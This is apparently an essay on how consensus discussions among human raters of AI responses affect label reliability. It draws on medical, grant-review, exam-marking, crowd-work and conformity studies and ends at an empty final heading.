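Most of this work checked the test questions, not AI responses, but for a smaller study, two doctoral students rated 900 single responses and 300 conversations as safe, unsafe or unsure. They settled disagreements by discussion, and a third reviewer decided the cases that both had marked as unsure. Their kappa of 0.76 must describe their ratings before the discussion, since they had no disagreements afterwards.

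*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) also measured agreement after discussion, though it audited Anthropic's preference data rather than rating responses for training. Five researchers sorted 6,501 items by the human value each one expressed, such as justice or the search for information. After several rounds of discussion, they independently labelled the same 200 items and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. That is far above the 0.25 in the mouse-tracking study, but the tasks differ, and these five people had already worked through the categories together. They settled later disagreements by discussing them, refining the definitions or asking a third person. Refining a definition partway through leaves earlier labels following the old wording unless somebody goes back and changes them.

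### What the developer has to decide

The four projects differ in who takes part and in what happens when the participants cannot agree.

| Project | Who takes part | What they discuss | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The two raters | Individual cases | Data teams, then algorithm developers |
| Dai and colleagues | Contractor's quality-control team and researchers | Ambiguities and questions | Not described |
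| Hazra and colleagues | The whole group after the pilot, then pairs of raters | Unclear categories, then individual cases | Senior researcher |
| Obi and colleagues | The researchers who label the data | Categories, then individual cases | Third person or clearer definitions |

A developer also has to decide whether raters see each other's first ratings before they talk. Seeing them saves time because raters can go straight to their disagreement, but it also lets a hesitant rater yield before hearing any reasons. One compromise is to show the raters' written reasons without names.

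The rater who speaks first can decide which part of the response the others look at again. The developer can let the raters choose who starts, pick someone at random, or ask a less certain rater to begin. Wen and colleagues do not say how their raters chose who spoke first.

The rule for resolving a deadlock can affect a discussion even when nobody uses it. Raters have less reason to give in if they know a neutral third person will decide, and more if escalation is slow or makes them look difficult. Whatever the rule, a ten-minute discussion between two raters uses 20 minutes of paid work, nearly enough for two more comparisons at Wen and colleagues' pace of 12 minutes each.

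Finally, the developer can keep the first ratings or overwrite them. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 cases, then discuss the other 30 until they agree. The final labels show 100% agreement, but that figure doesn't measure how clear the cases were. Only the first ratings show that the raters disagreed on 30 cases, and which rater changed their mind.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point to courts as a model because a divided court issues one binding ruling but also records the dissenting opinions. They also note that NVIDIA first released only average scores for HelpSteer2 and later added the individual ratings. A developer can therefore publish a single label without hiding the disagreement behind it.

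### One case, two labels

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to eat cooked rice left on the counter overnight. Response A is a two-sentence warning to throw the rice away, because bacteria can leave a toxin in it that heat does not destroy. Response B is longer and friendlier and gives useful storage tips, but it ends with the false claim that thorough reheating makes the rice safe. Under the guidelines, false safety advice is a serious fault.

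Two raters, Maya and Tom, judge the case separately. Maya notices the false claim in B but likes the rest of it, so she marks A as slightly better. Tom stops reading before the end and marks B as much better.

In the first design, Tom and Maya join a call with both ratings on the screen. Tom has been on the project longer and speaks first. He praises the storage tips and argues that the guidelines favour complete answers. Maya has rated a dozen other cases since then and remembers only that A seemed more careful. Since she preferred A only weakly and he feels strongly, she agrees to B. The developer records B and overwrites the first ratings.

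In the second design, each rater highlights the passage that decided their rating and writes a sentence about it before seeing the other's rating. The rater with the weaker preference speaks first. Maya reads out the claim about reheating, Tom finds it at the end of the response, and they look up whether heat destroys the toxin. They agree on A. The developer records A and keeps both initial ratings.

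The raters began with the same opinions in both designs, so the different labels came from the procedure. Without discussion, averaging their ratings would have favoured B, because the ratings on NVIDIA's scale (with positive numbers for B) are −1 and 3, which average 1. Wen and colleagues' algorithm would have recorded a tie. A good discussion can therefore find an error that a fixed rule would miss. The second design could still fail, for instance if Maya had highlighted a true statement that she believed was false and Tom had trusted her without checking.

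### How little developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of meeting produced a label. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents on six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Developers mostly explained raters' tasks, such as comparing two responses, but gave much less detail about how they chose and trained raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. According to Xu and colleagues, who cite this survey, developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

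Developers have become more open about some other things. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored 14 developers on 100 indicators, including whether they disclose what they pay for data work. The average score was 58, up from 37 for ten developers six months earlier, partly because the researchers now asked developers to submit information themselves. Most or all developers still disclosed little in some areas, including data labour.

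Academic papers have similar gaps. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of language technology research from 2018 to 2025, found that papers often leave out raters' pay, backgrounds and training, and how the researchers checked quality. It cautions that a missing description does not prove that a project skipped these steps. But if a paper reports only that raters resolved disagreements through discussion, a reader cannot tell whether they worked like Maya and Tom in the first design or in the second.

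## Whether discussion makes ratings more reliable

Maya and Tom agreed in both designs, once on the wrong label and once on the right one, so a developer could not tell from their agreement alone which meeting had produced the right label. The developer would learn more by comparing their label with one from a separate pair of raters.

Suppose one pair of raters scores an AI response 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, discusses it and settles on 2. Another pair scores the same response 3 and 5 and settles on 5 after discussion. The raters within each pair now agree, but the gap between the two pairs' average scores has grown from one point (3 and 4) to three (2 and 5).

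In this example, within-group agreement has risen because the raters who talked to each other now give the same score. But between-group reliability, which is how closely separate groups agree on the same case, has fallen. Developers need between-group reliability because a reward model learns little about a response from a label that depends on which pair happened to rate it. Measuring it takes more work, since a second group has to repeat the whole procedure on the same cases.

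Discussion does not always push pairs apart. If each pair had averaged its two ratings, the pairs would have settled on 3 and 4, and the gap between them would have stayed at one point. Because the pairs never speak to each other, the gap is likely to close only if something in the case, such as a false claim or a clear rule, leads both to the same answer.

Researchers in medicine and grant review have compared separate groups directly.

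### Physicians and hospital records

In one such comparison, 13 physicians reviewed the records of 95 hospital patients who had suffered severe harm connected with abnormal laboratory results, such as low potassium or kidney failure. They made 741 reviews, nearly eight per record. Each physician first judged alone how far medical care had caused the harm and how good the care had been. The physicians then discussed their differences in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the record again.

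A reliability of 1 would mean that ratings differ only because the records do, and 0 would mean that the ratings do not distinguish one record from another.

| Judgement | Physicians compared | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the harm | Partners in a pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Whether care caused the harm | Members of different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Overall quality of care | Partners in a pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
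| Overall quality of care | Members of different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion brought partners' ratings much closer together but barely increased agreement between members of different pairs. A hospital that compared only partners' ratings would have concluded that discussion had greatly improved its reviews.

Developers usually keep one label per case, so they also need to know how reliable a pair's joint rating is. The table allows a rough estimate. If w is the reliability within pairs, b is the reliability between pairs, and all ratings vary by about the same amount, the reliability of a pair's average is

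2b / (1 + w)

For the cause of harm, this gives 2 × 0.36 / 1.46 = 0.49 before discussion and 2 × 0.40 / 1.71 = 0.47 after it. For quality of care, the results are 0.21 and 0.22. By this estimate, averaging the physicians' separate ratings would have been about as reliable as having them talk. A higher w lowers the result because partners who agree more also share more of their errors.

Partners also agreed more than members of different pairs did before they discussed a record (0.46 against 0.36 for the cause of harm, and 0.35 against 0.14 for quality). Physicians who keep working together seem to learn each other's standards. If AI raters do the same, the first ratings from two people who have been paired for weeks aren't fully independent, even if the developer keeps those ratings, as in Maya and Tom's second design.

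Clearing up factual discrepancies helped a little less than one might expect, given that the facts in a record are the same for every pair. Perhaps most disagreements were about how much to fault the care, which the record does not settle.

### Four panels and one pool of grant applications

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, ran a similar comparison with larger groups. They recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and divided them into four panels of 8 to 12. The panels reviewed applications from the same pool of 25 real cancer research applications, with the applicants' names changed.

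The panels followed the NIH's usual procedure. Three reviewers read each application and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the stronger half of its applications for about 15 minutes each. In each discussion, the three reviewers announced their scores, summarised their criticisms and took questions, and then every panel member gave a final score. Most participants who answered a survey said the meeting was very similar or identical to a real one.

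The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works even if each reviewer scores only some of the applications. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For scores on a scale, D_o is usually the average squared difference between two scores for the same application. D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole set, regardless of application. If one application gets a 2 and a 3, and another gets a 6 and a 7, D_o is 1 and D_e is 11.3, so alpha is 0.91. If one application instead gets a 2 and a 7, and the other gets a 3 and a 6, D_e is unchanged but D_o rises to 17, so alpha is −0.5. Alpha is negative because the average squared difference is larger between scores for the same application than between scores in the whole set.

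The presentation *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) treats an alpha of 0.8 as reliable and 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions. Individual reviewers' preliminary scores had an alpha of 0.084, barely better than chance. After discussion, alpha within panels was 0.665, almost enough for tentative conclusions. Between panels it was −0.052, so one panel's score for an application did not help predict another's.

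Pier and colleagues predicted that the panels' final scores would vary less than the reviewers' preliminary ones. This was reasonable, because a final score averages the opinions of a whole panel. Averaging the three preliminary scores without a meeting should have raised reliability to about 0.22, if alpha can stand in for ρ in the Spearman–Brown formula. The panels' final scores did not show even that modest gain.

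With so few applications, the drop from 0.084 to −0.052 may be due to chance. The applications were also fairly similar in quality, since 16 of the 25 had won funding on their first submission and the panels discussed only the stronger half. When all the applications are good, D_e is small and alpha can be low even if panels differ by only a point. However, alpha still rose sharply within panels despite this similarity.

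Video recordings suggest how this happened. The NIH attaches an adjective to each score but leaves reviewers to decide what separates an "exceptional" application from an "outstanding" one. Panels worked this out during the meetings, for instance when someone remarked that a reviewer's comments were harsher than the score. Carnes and Pier counted 71 such exchanges, totaling about 31 minutes across the four meetings. Panels that spent longer on them converged more, though four panels are too few to establish a pattern.

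They also link convergence within panels to divergence between panels, with a correlation of −0.606. The correlation is presumably negative because of how they coded convergence. If they are right, each panel was setting its own scale. A team of AI raters that decides on a call what "slightly better" means could do the same, and its members could become consistent with each other but not with other teams.

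### How common the pattern is

Low agreement between individual reviewers is normal in peer review. According to *The present and future of peer review* (2025), an analysis of 45 studies found an average correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers of the same manuscript. Discussion seldom seems to help. Pier and colleagues cite a 2012 Finnish study by Fogelholm and others, who randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, gave both the same 65 applications, and found that discussion did not make the ratings more reliable. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (2023) reports that in earlier research, discussion increased agreement within groups but did not improve agreement between groups, which often fell.

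Raters sometimes disagree little even before discussion. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (2015) examined a large European funding scheme in which about three experts rate each proposal independently and then hold a consensus meeting. The experts agreed closely before the meeting, and their initial ratings were also close to the final score. The researchers suggest that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. Because only one group discussed each proposal, the data cannot show whether another group would have reached the same score.

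Discussion also changes few decisions in grant review. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (2020) cites estimates that it changes whether a proposal is funded in only 10% to 13% of cases. Meeting could still be justified if most of those changes corrected mistakes, but grant reviewers have no known correct decisions to check them against.

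### Essays and eye images

Research on other kinds of rating is more encouraging, though much depends on what the researchers counted as the correct answer.

*Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment* (2017) analysed 524 scores from the writing section of a placement exam in academic English. It used a statistical model to separate severity, which is how harshly a rater marks everyone, from bias, which is unusual harshness or leniency towards particular test takers or parts of the marking scheme. When raters negotiated their differences, their severity stayed the same but measured bias fell greatly.

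These measures do not require an independently established correct score. The model detects bias from scores that depart from the pattern in the rest of the data. If a rater who is harsh on grammar adopts a colleague's score, that rater no longer stands out, whether the colleague had the better argument or was just more stubborn. Three raters said in interviews that negotiation gave them a finer understanding of the marking categories. This is a better sign that discussion helps, because that understanding could also improve their later ratings, but raters may not judge their own improvement accurately.

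In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had doctors grade photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes on a five-step scale. Three retina specialists graded each image alone, then discussed any image they had graded differently until all three agreed. The researchers call this adjudication, but it was a consensus meeting, because no specialist had authority over the others.

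The researchers then compared the final grades with those the specialists had given before talking. Individual specialists had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the images with a final grade of moderate disease or worse. A majority vote of the three would have caught 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only through discussion.

The correct answer in this comparison was the consensus of the same three specialists, so the consensus gets a perfect score by definition. If a confident specialist had wrongly persuaded the others that an image showed disease, that image would count as a case that the majority vote had missed.

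Still, many of the corrections were probably real. The researchers also compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, and a retina specialist looked for the cause of each of the 193 differences. In 36% the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and another 20% involved artifacts, such as marks from dust on the lens. During discussion, a specialist can point to a bulge a colleague missed, or show that the same speck appears in several photographs.

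Krause and colleagues also checked the consensus grades with an AI model, which they trained on grades from people who had not taken part in the discussions. They tested the model with increasingly sharp images and measured how often it ranked an image with disease above one without. For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised this figure from 95.2% to 98.4% when the consensus decided which images showed disease, but by less than one percentage point when the majority vote did. Sharper images should help a model match labels that reflect small details, so the consensus probably captured details that the majority vote had missed. The check is not fully independent, because the researchers used other consensus grades to choose the model's settings.

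In some discussions, the specialists settled on a convention rather than establishing a fact. They found that the official definitions did not always separate moderate from severe disease, for example when an image showed many haemorrhages. Agreeing on more precise definitions resolved many of their disagreements. Three other specialists might have drawn the line elsewhere, as the grant panels did.

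Medical AI projects have no standard grading practice. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) examined 167 datasets for testing AI systems that analyse eye images. At least 29 relied on one grader per image. When graders disagreed, some projects held discussions, some took a majority vote and others asked a senior clinician to decide.

### Crowd workers who exchange arguments

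The strongest evidence that discussion helps comes from studies of crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online. In these studies, researchers could check the answers against something other than the group's own opinion.

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a particular place. The task's official guidelines determined the correct answer: a national politician counts as having lived in the country, but working in a town does not prove that someone lived there. Workers gave an answer and wrote a reason for it. If they disagreed with an earlier worker, they read that person's argument and could then change their answer, but the workers never talked to each other.

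On ten difficult sentences, workers who only gave an answer were right 59% of the time. Those who completed a longer procedure, which included writing a reason and reading other people's arguments, were right 71% of the time, but they had already reached 66% before reading the arguments. Writing a reason may therefore account for more than half of the gain, although the researchers could not rule out that more careful people had stayed for the longer task.

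The complete system also selected workers who wrote complex explanations. At the same cost per sentence, it reached 84% accuracy on 20 sentences, compared with 64% for a method in the Dawid-Skene family and 58% for a majority vote. Independent ratings stopped improving after three or four workers because most people misunderstood the same sentences. An argument from someone who knows the rule can sometimes correct this shared misunderstanding.

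The test may exaggerate the benefit, though. All 20 sentences showed that the person had lived in the place, so the right answer was always "yes", and any procedure that nudged workers towards "yes" would have looked accurate. In an early version, bad arguments led almost as many workers away from right answers as good arguments led to them. When Drapeau and colleagues wrote the arguments themselves, workers changed 46% of their answers, compared with 20% when they read other workers' arguments, but the researchers found no difference in the share of changes that led to the right answer.

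*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the stored arguments with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. It used 23 sentences, mostly the same ones as before, and answers were judged by the same guidelines. Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when workers only read a written counterargument. The workers had learned short names for the rules and could cite them in the chat. One worker pointed out that Louisiana is not a country, so a rule about countries could not apply. When workers changed their answers, an argument had convinced them in 79% of cases, and they had learned something about the task in 18%.

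The conversations were expensive. Each took an average of 225 seconds, against 14 seconds for reading a counterargument and reconsidering.

Chen and colleagues also gave 12 workers a set of word puzzles. In a practice puzzle, workers had to pick which of "business", "card" and "knot" was related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The answer was "card", because business is related to corporations and a knot is a unit of speed. Average accuracy on the real puzzles, which had about 7 to 10 options, rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. The researchers had designed each puzzle to have one best answer and checked it with expert testers.

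This experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered the puzzles alone, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering them rather than from discussion. Workers could also discuss the same puzzle with several partners and repeat an argument they had heard earlier, so a good explanation could spread through the whole pool. A persuasive but poor argument could spread the same way on a question without a demonstrable answer.

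In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of discussion separately from the effect of reconsidering an answer. They used the task about where people had lived or, in some sentences, died, and took the correct answers for 25 sentences from the official guidelines. One set of workers reconsidered their answers alone, and another also saw how other people had answered. In the main experiment, workers discussed their disagreements by text in groups of up to three, under made-up names, and then each gave a final answer. Discussion made the answers more accurate, but reconsidering them did not, even when workers knew that others disagreed.

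The groups without discussion were small, with 24 and 26 workers. The researchers also left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", which could raise the measured accuracy if workers chose it for the hardest sentences. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the content of a discussion can correct mistakes.

When two workers initially disagreed with a third, the group adopted the majority's answer about half the time. Schaekermann and colleagues take this as a sign that the procedure discouraged people from simply following the majority. But the other half includes groups that never agreed, so the result does not show that dissenters won as often as majorities. Discussions were more likely to reach the right answer when one member wrote much more than the others, possibly because a well-informed person was explaining the rule.

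### Which cases gain from a discussion

If a discussion brings people to the correct answer, it also makes separate groups agree. Workers from two separate groups who are each right on 98.8% of the puzzles must give the same answer at least 97.6% of the time. The physicians and grant reviewers had no correct answer to move towards. They could correct each other on facts, but the records and applications did not show how much those facts should count.

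Agreement within a group does not show that the case had a right answer. Schaekermann and colleagues also asked groups to decide whether product reviews were sarcastic, a question with no answer key. These groups settled their disagreements about as often as the groups working on the sentences. Groups were less likely to reach agreement when members attributed their disagreement to personal taste, an unclear definition or contradictory evidence in the text.

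Discussion of AI responses is therefore most promising when one rater can show the other something, such as an arithmetic error, an invented source or a false claim like the one about reheated rice. Gains on ordinary cases will probably be smaller than in the crowd experiments, which deliberately used difficult sentences. The workers in those experiments had also passed tests on the rules before they argued.

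Discussion is harder to justify for matters of taste. Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast and gets one funny response and one sentimental one. One pair of raters may settle on the funny toast and another on the sentimental one, each for good reasons. The developer would learn more about how opinion divides from independent ratings by all four people. When a guideline is unclear, discussion can make one group consistent, but other groups will not follow its decision unless somebody writes it into the guideline.

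Many preference comparisons mix facts with taste. One response may give the right date in a cold tone, while the other is warm but gets the date wrong. Two raters can quickly look up the date and still disagree about whether the error outweighs the tone. If they keep talking until they agree on a winner, their label will depend partly on a trade-off that another pair might have made differently, even after checking the same date.

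## How a dominant rater changes the outcome

When two raters cannot prove which trade-off is right, the label may depend on which of them gives in. A rater who speaks first, sounds certain or refuses to compromise can win most of these arguments. This does little harm if that rater usually has the better judgement. But if confident raters are no more accurate than hesitant ones, the labels mostly reflect one rater's opinion even though the developer paid for two.

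### Persuasion and pressure

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons people follow others. Under informational influence, a person accepts what someone else says as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, a person goes along to meet someone else's expectations, perhaps to avoid ridicule. If Maya prefers A but then agrees to B, the developer records B whichever influence led her to agree. The influence is informational if Tom shows her a sentence she missed and she changes her mind. It is normative if she still thinks A is better but agrees because Tom is getting impatient.

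Informational influence doesn't require an argument. Deutsch and Gerard compare it to learning that a trusted measuring instrument's reading differs from what one sees, which would make most people look again. Similarly, a rater can sensibly give weight to the unexplained opinion of a colleague who is usually right.

The classic demonstration of yielding to a group used a task with an obvious answer. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, seated one male student among accomplices and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The student sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else before he answered. The accomplices had instructions not to argue with the student or look surprised.

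The 123 students in the experiment gave wrong answers on 36.8% of these 12 comparisons. Another 37 students, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, were wrong on 0.7%. When the accomplices answered correctly, the 123 students made only three errors in 738 judgements, so poor eyesight or boredom cannot explain the result.

About 24% of the students never gave in to the majority, while six of the 123 gave in every time. The Psychologist reports that when Griggs checked 20 textbooks, 16 mentioned the three-quarters of students who followed the majority at least once, but none mentioned the 95% who defied it at least once.

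Deutsch and Gerard varied Asch's experiment to find out how much people yielded because of pressure. Each of their 101 students judged 36 sets of lines, half of them from memory, alongside what appeared to be three other participants. On 24 sets, the other three gave a wrong answer. In the anonymous version, partitions separated the students, who pressed buttons to answer and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' choices.

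| Condition | Average errors in the others' direction, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Face to face, after writing down an unsigned answer | 1.67 |
| Face to face, after writing down a signed answer for the experimenter | 2.52 |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on an erasable pad | 3.90 |

Anonymity reduced the errors but left most of them. Deutsch and Gerard conclude that students also treated the others' answers as evidence. However, many students had not realised their answers were anonymous, so some of the remaining errors may have come from pressure.

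The researchers told students that the five best groups out of twenty would win theatre tickets, and that every member's mistakes would count against the group. Copying a wrong answer therefore made a prize less likely, yet errors more than doubled. Seven of the 15 students in this condition said without prompting that they felt obligated to the others, while none in the ordinary anonymous condition did.

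Writing an answer down first helped most, cutting face-to-face errors by roughly two-thirds to three-quarters, even when students knew they would throw the paper away. Writing on an erasable pad helped less. The researchers suspected that students who wrote on ordinary paper felt that others could see their answers.

Most consensus meetings begin with ratings that people have already recorded, so Asch's 36.8% is probably higher than the rate at which raters yield against their own judgement. But the students in his experiments and in Deutsch and Gerard's answered within moments, while a rater may have to defend a rating made several hours and dozens of cases earlier.

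AI responses are also harder to judge than lines. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students averaged 2.60 errors when they judged lines from memory and 2.20 when they could see them. Those who started with the memory set made more errors over the whole session than those who started with the visible lines (5.71 against 4.12). Deutsch and Gerard suggest that people who have given in once find it easier to do so again. A rater whose first few disputes are over difficult cases might then concede too quickly on clear ones.

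A meeting between two raters also differs from both experiments in that neither rater faces a united group. Unity matters because a single accomplice who broke with the majority cut conformity by about 80%, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*. In a meeting of three, a rater who disagrees with the other two has no such ally.

### The influence weight

A developer that keeps the first ratings can work out how much each rater contributed to the result. The influence weight is the share of the final rating that comes from one rater's initial rating. If two raters start at a and b and settle on F, the first rater's weight w satisfies

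F = w × a + (1 − w) × b

which gives

w = (F − b) / (a − b)

If the raters start at 5 and 2 and settle on 4, the first rater's weight is (4 − 2) / (5 − 2), or 0.67, and the second rater's is 0.33. Settling on the midpoint would give each rater a weight of 0.5, and adopting the first rater's score would give that rater a weight of 1.

The formula is undefined when the raters start with the same rating, and it fails when both move in the same direction. If raters at 5 and 4 discover that a response cites an invented source and settle on 2, the first rater's weight is −2. Neither rater prevailed, because the discovery changed both their minds.

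When two raters disagree and must choose between A and B, one always gets a weight of 1 and the other gets 0. The same happens when their whole-number scores differ by one point and they settle on one of the two. A single case is therefore weak evidence about dominance, and the developer needs to average the weights over many disagreements. An average over only a few can still be misleading. If two raters are equally likely to win each of ten disagreements, one of them will win at least eight about 11% of the time.

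A rater's high weight doesn't show why they prevailed. In the second design for the rice case, Maya's weight was 1 because she had found a false claim that Tom hadn't read.

### When dominance does harm

Whether a high weight does harm depends on who has it. Suppose two raters score a response, neither tends to score too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The better rater's errors have a variance of 1 and the other's have a variance of 4, which means the second rater is typically off by twice as much. If the better rater has weight w, the error variance of the joint score is

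w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4

| Weight of the better rater | Error variance of the joint score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 2.60 |
| 0 | 4.00 |

If the raters' error variances are 1 and 4, the best weight for the more accurate rater is 4 / (1 + 4), or 0.8. An equal split is worse than letting that rater decide alone, so the developer gains when the more accurate rater dominates. But if the less accurate rater has the 0.8 weight, the variance is more than twice that of an equal split.

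If dominance is unrelated to accuracy, the better rater has a weight of 0.8 in half of such pairs, and the worse rater does in the other half. The average variance is then (0.80 + 2.60) / 2 = 1.70, compared with 1.25 for equal weights. To do as well as equal weights, the dominant rater would have to be the more accurate one in three out of four pairs, since 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 2.60 = 1.25.

Dominance makes the joint score less accurate even when the two raters are equally good. If each rater has a variance of 1, equal weights give a joint score with a variance of 0.50, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.68. The variance rises because the joint score gives too much weight to one person's mistakes, which the other person's rating could have partly cancelled.

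These calculations model a meeting as a mix of two ratings, so they leave out any errors the raters discover by talking. They apply best to disagreements in which neither side has anything new to show the other.

### Why dominant people gain influence

Group members can't always tell who is most accurate, and research on student groups suggests that they often give influence on some other basis. Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, argue that dominant people gain influence by behaving in ways that make them look competent.

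Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts* describes experiments in which groups of college students spent 45 minutes laying the groundwork for a business, then rated one another on intelligence, judgement and other traits. They considered the people who spoke most often to be the smartest. Yet the students who emerged as leaders had the same average scores as the others on the SAT, an American college admission test. By this account, dominant people took charge mainly because they spoke up first and nobody questioned them.

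The groups also worked on maths problems, where answers are right or wrong. Students still thought the talkative members were the smartest, although these members gave more wrong answers than the quieter ones. In Management Issues' *survival of the loudest*, Anderson says that the most dominant quarter gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36% of the time, though both quarters were equally competent.

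This difference may be enough to explain the extra mistakes. Suppose 70% of each member's answers are right. Over 100 problems, a dominant member would offer 44 right answers and 19 wrong ones, and a quiet member 25 right and 11 wrong. A teammate who remembered only the right answers would think the dominant member was much better at maths.

Raters who work together for months have more time to judge one another than these students had, but they can learn who is accurate only if they find out which answers were right. Some projects give them that chance by including cases with known answers. In an ordinary preference comparison, the only result raters see is the label they agreed on, and a dominant rater's opinion will repeatedly seem to match it.

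### Dominance among exam raters

Exam boards have long used score negotiations, and researchers have recorded some of them. In these recordings, the rater who talks most is often not the one who prevails.

Ahmadi (2020) analysed three sessions in which five Iranian raters negotiated scores for English speaking tests. Some raters clearly dominated, but they did not necessarily take more turns, talk more or cause more score changes. As the raters talked, they developed a shared understanding of the criteria and the scoring method, which played a key part in how dominance arose.

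An influence weight can miss this kind of dominance. Suppose Tom convinces Maya in their first week that "helpful" means "complete". From then on, she marks the longer response as better before they discuss a case. Their initial ratings now agree on most cases, so there are few disagreements from which to calculate a weight, even though Tom's view shapes all her ratings.

*Co-equal Participation and Accuracy Perceptions in Communal Writing Assessment* (Lindhardsen, 2020), a larger study, found a more even balance between raters. It recorded ten pairs of experienced raters who marked essays from a Danish school-leaving exam in English. The raters in each pair scored 15 essays separately on a ten-point scale, then met to agree on final scores. They already agreed on 70 of the 150 scores and met halfway on 15. On the other 65, one rater moved further from their first score than the other did.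 In most of these 65 cases, the first scores were one point apart and the scale had no half points, so one rater had to concede.

Lindhardsen concludes that the raters showed signs of equal engagement, though her counts are mixed. Partners' shares of the words differed by 15% on average and by 38% at most. The difference in words was statistically significant in four pairs, and the difference in the number of substantive contributions, such as judgements and interpretations, was statistically significant in six.

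Raters who talked more did not have more influence over the scores. The more talkative rater prevailed more often in only four of the ten pairs. The most talkative rater, whom Lindhardsen calls Hans, spoke about two-thirds of the words in his meetings but prevailed on two essays, while his partner prevailed on four. Perhaps some raters talk at length because they are losing the argument, or because they are explaining why they have changed their minds.

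In the most lopsided pair, Astrid won nine disagreements and Helle won one. This may reflect real dominance, but chance could also produce it. If all ten pairs had ten disagreements each and settled every one by tossing a coin, at least one pair would end up this lopsided about one time in five.

Lindhardsen also asked raters to review the cases where their first scores had differed. In 95% of them, raters considered the final score more accurate than their own original one. This suggests that raters were persuaded more than pressured, because people who had only given in would presumably still prefer their own score. However, Lindhardsen warns that these raters belonged to a national marking corps and may have wanted to justify their profession. People also readily adopt a choice as their own, as Wu's raters did when they defended responses they had not picked.

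People who take part in a discussion may not notice who controls it. Lindhardsen cites a 1998 study by Moss, Schutz and Collins of mathematics teachers' portfolios, in which raters reported no significant inequality, but the researchers noticed that one rater usually wrote down the final judgement. If two AI raters phrase their reasons differently, the one who types them decides which version the developer reads.

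None of this shows whether the raters who prevailed were right, but a 2005 study by Johnson and others, which Lindhardsen summarises, offers some evidence. The agreed essay scores matched one rater's original scores more often than the other's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Where one rater did dominate, the agreed scores still correlated at 0.86 with an expert committee's scores. Overall, agreed scores came about as close to the experts' scores as simple averages did.

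If inaccurate raters had often dominated, the agreed scores should have been further from the experts' scores than the averages were. Cases where better raters dominated, or where raters corrected errors by talking, may have made up for some bad decisions. But the experts may also share the raters' conventions, whether or not those conventions are sound.

Counting words and concessions does not distinguish a good argument from persistence. For *Rater Negotiation Scheme* (2020), Sevgi-Sole and Ünaldı recorded 99 negotiations among 30 teachers of English at a university language school and classified each contribution by its role in the argument. A developer could use a similar scheme to check whether a rater who gave way had just heard a reason or only a repeated opinion.

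### Pressure from colleagues and chairs

In a larger meeting, the chair can influence the result by deciding who speaks and when the discussion ends. The research on this comes mainly from grant panels. In *Laughter and the Chair*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019) studied remarks about scoring at NIH review meetings, where they had earlier found agreement within panels but not between them. A reviewer might admit that their own score was generous, or another panel member might call it generous. Only remarks by other members were associated with changes in the reviewers' scores.

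A remark like "that was generous" adds no facts about the application. It can embarrass the reviewer, but the reviewer can also learn from it how the rest of the panel uses the scale, so the influence may be partly informational. The researchers looked closely at five cases in which a reviewer announced a new score right after such talk. They attribute the changes to social pressure, including pressure from laughter and from the chair. The five cases illustrate how this happens, but they don't establish how common it is.

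A chair can also protect quieter members. In *‘Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?’*, members of basic science and public health panels all said a strong chair was necessary to keep the group on task and treat proposals fairly. One remembered chairs who thanked a vocal member and asked to hear from two more people before the panel scored the proposal.

None of the members interviewed thought the chair had unduly influenced the outcome for any proposal. They saw the chair's opinion as one expert view among others. But a chair who speaks with authority may sway people without their noticing, and interviews would not reveal that. Someone who leads a calibration session for AI raters could, like the chair, both offer opinions on the cases and decide whose opinions the group hears.

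### Why deliberative groups showed little domination

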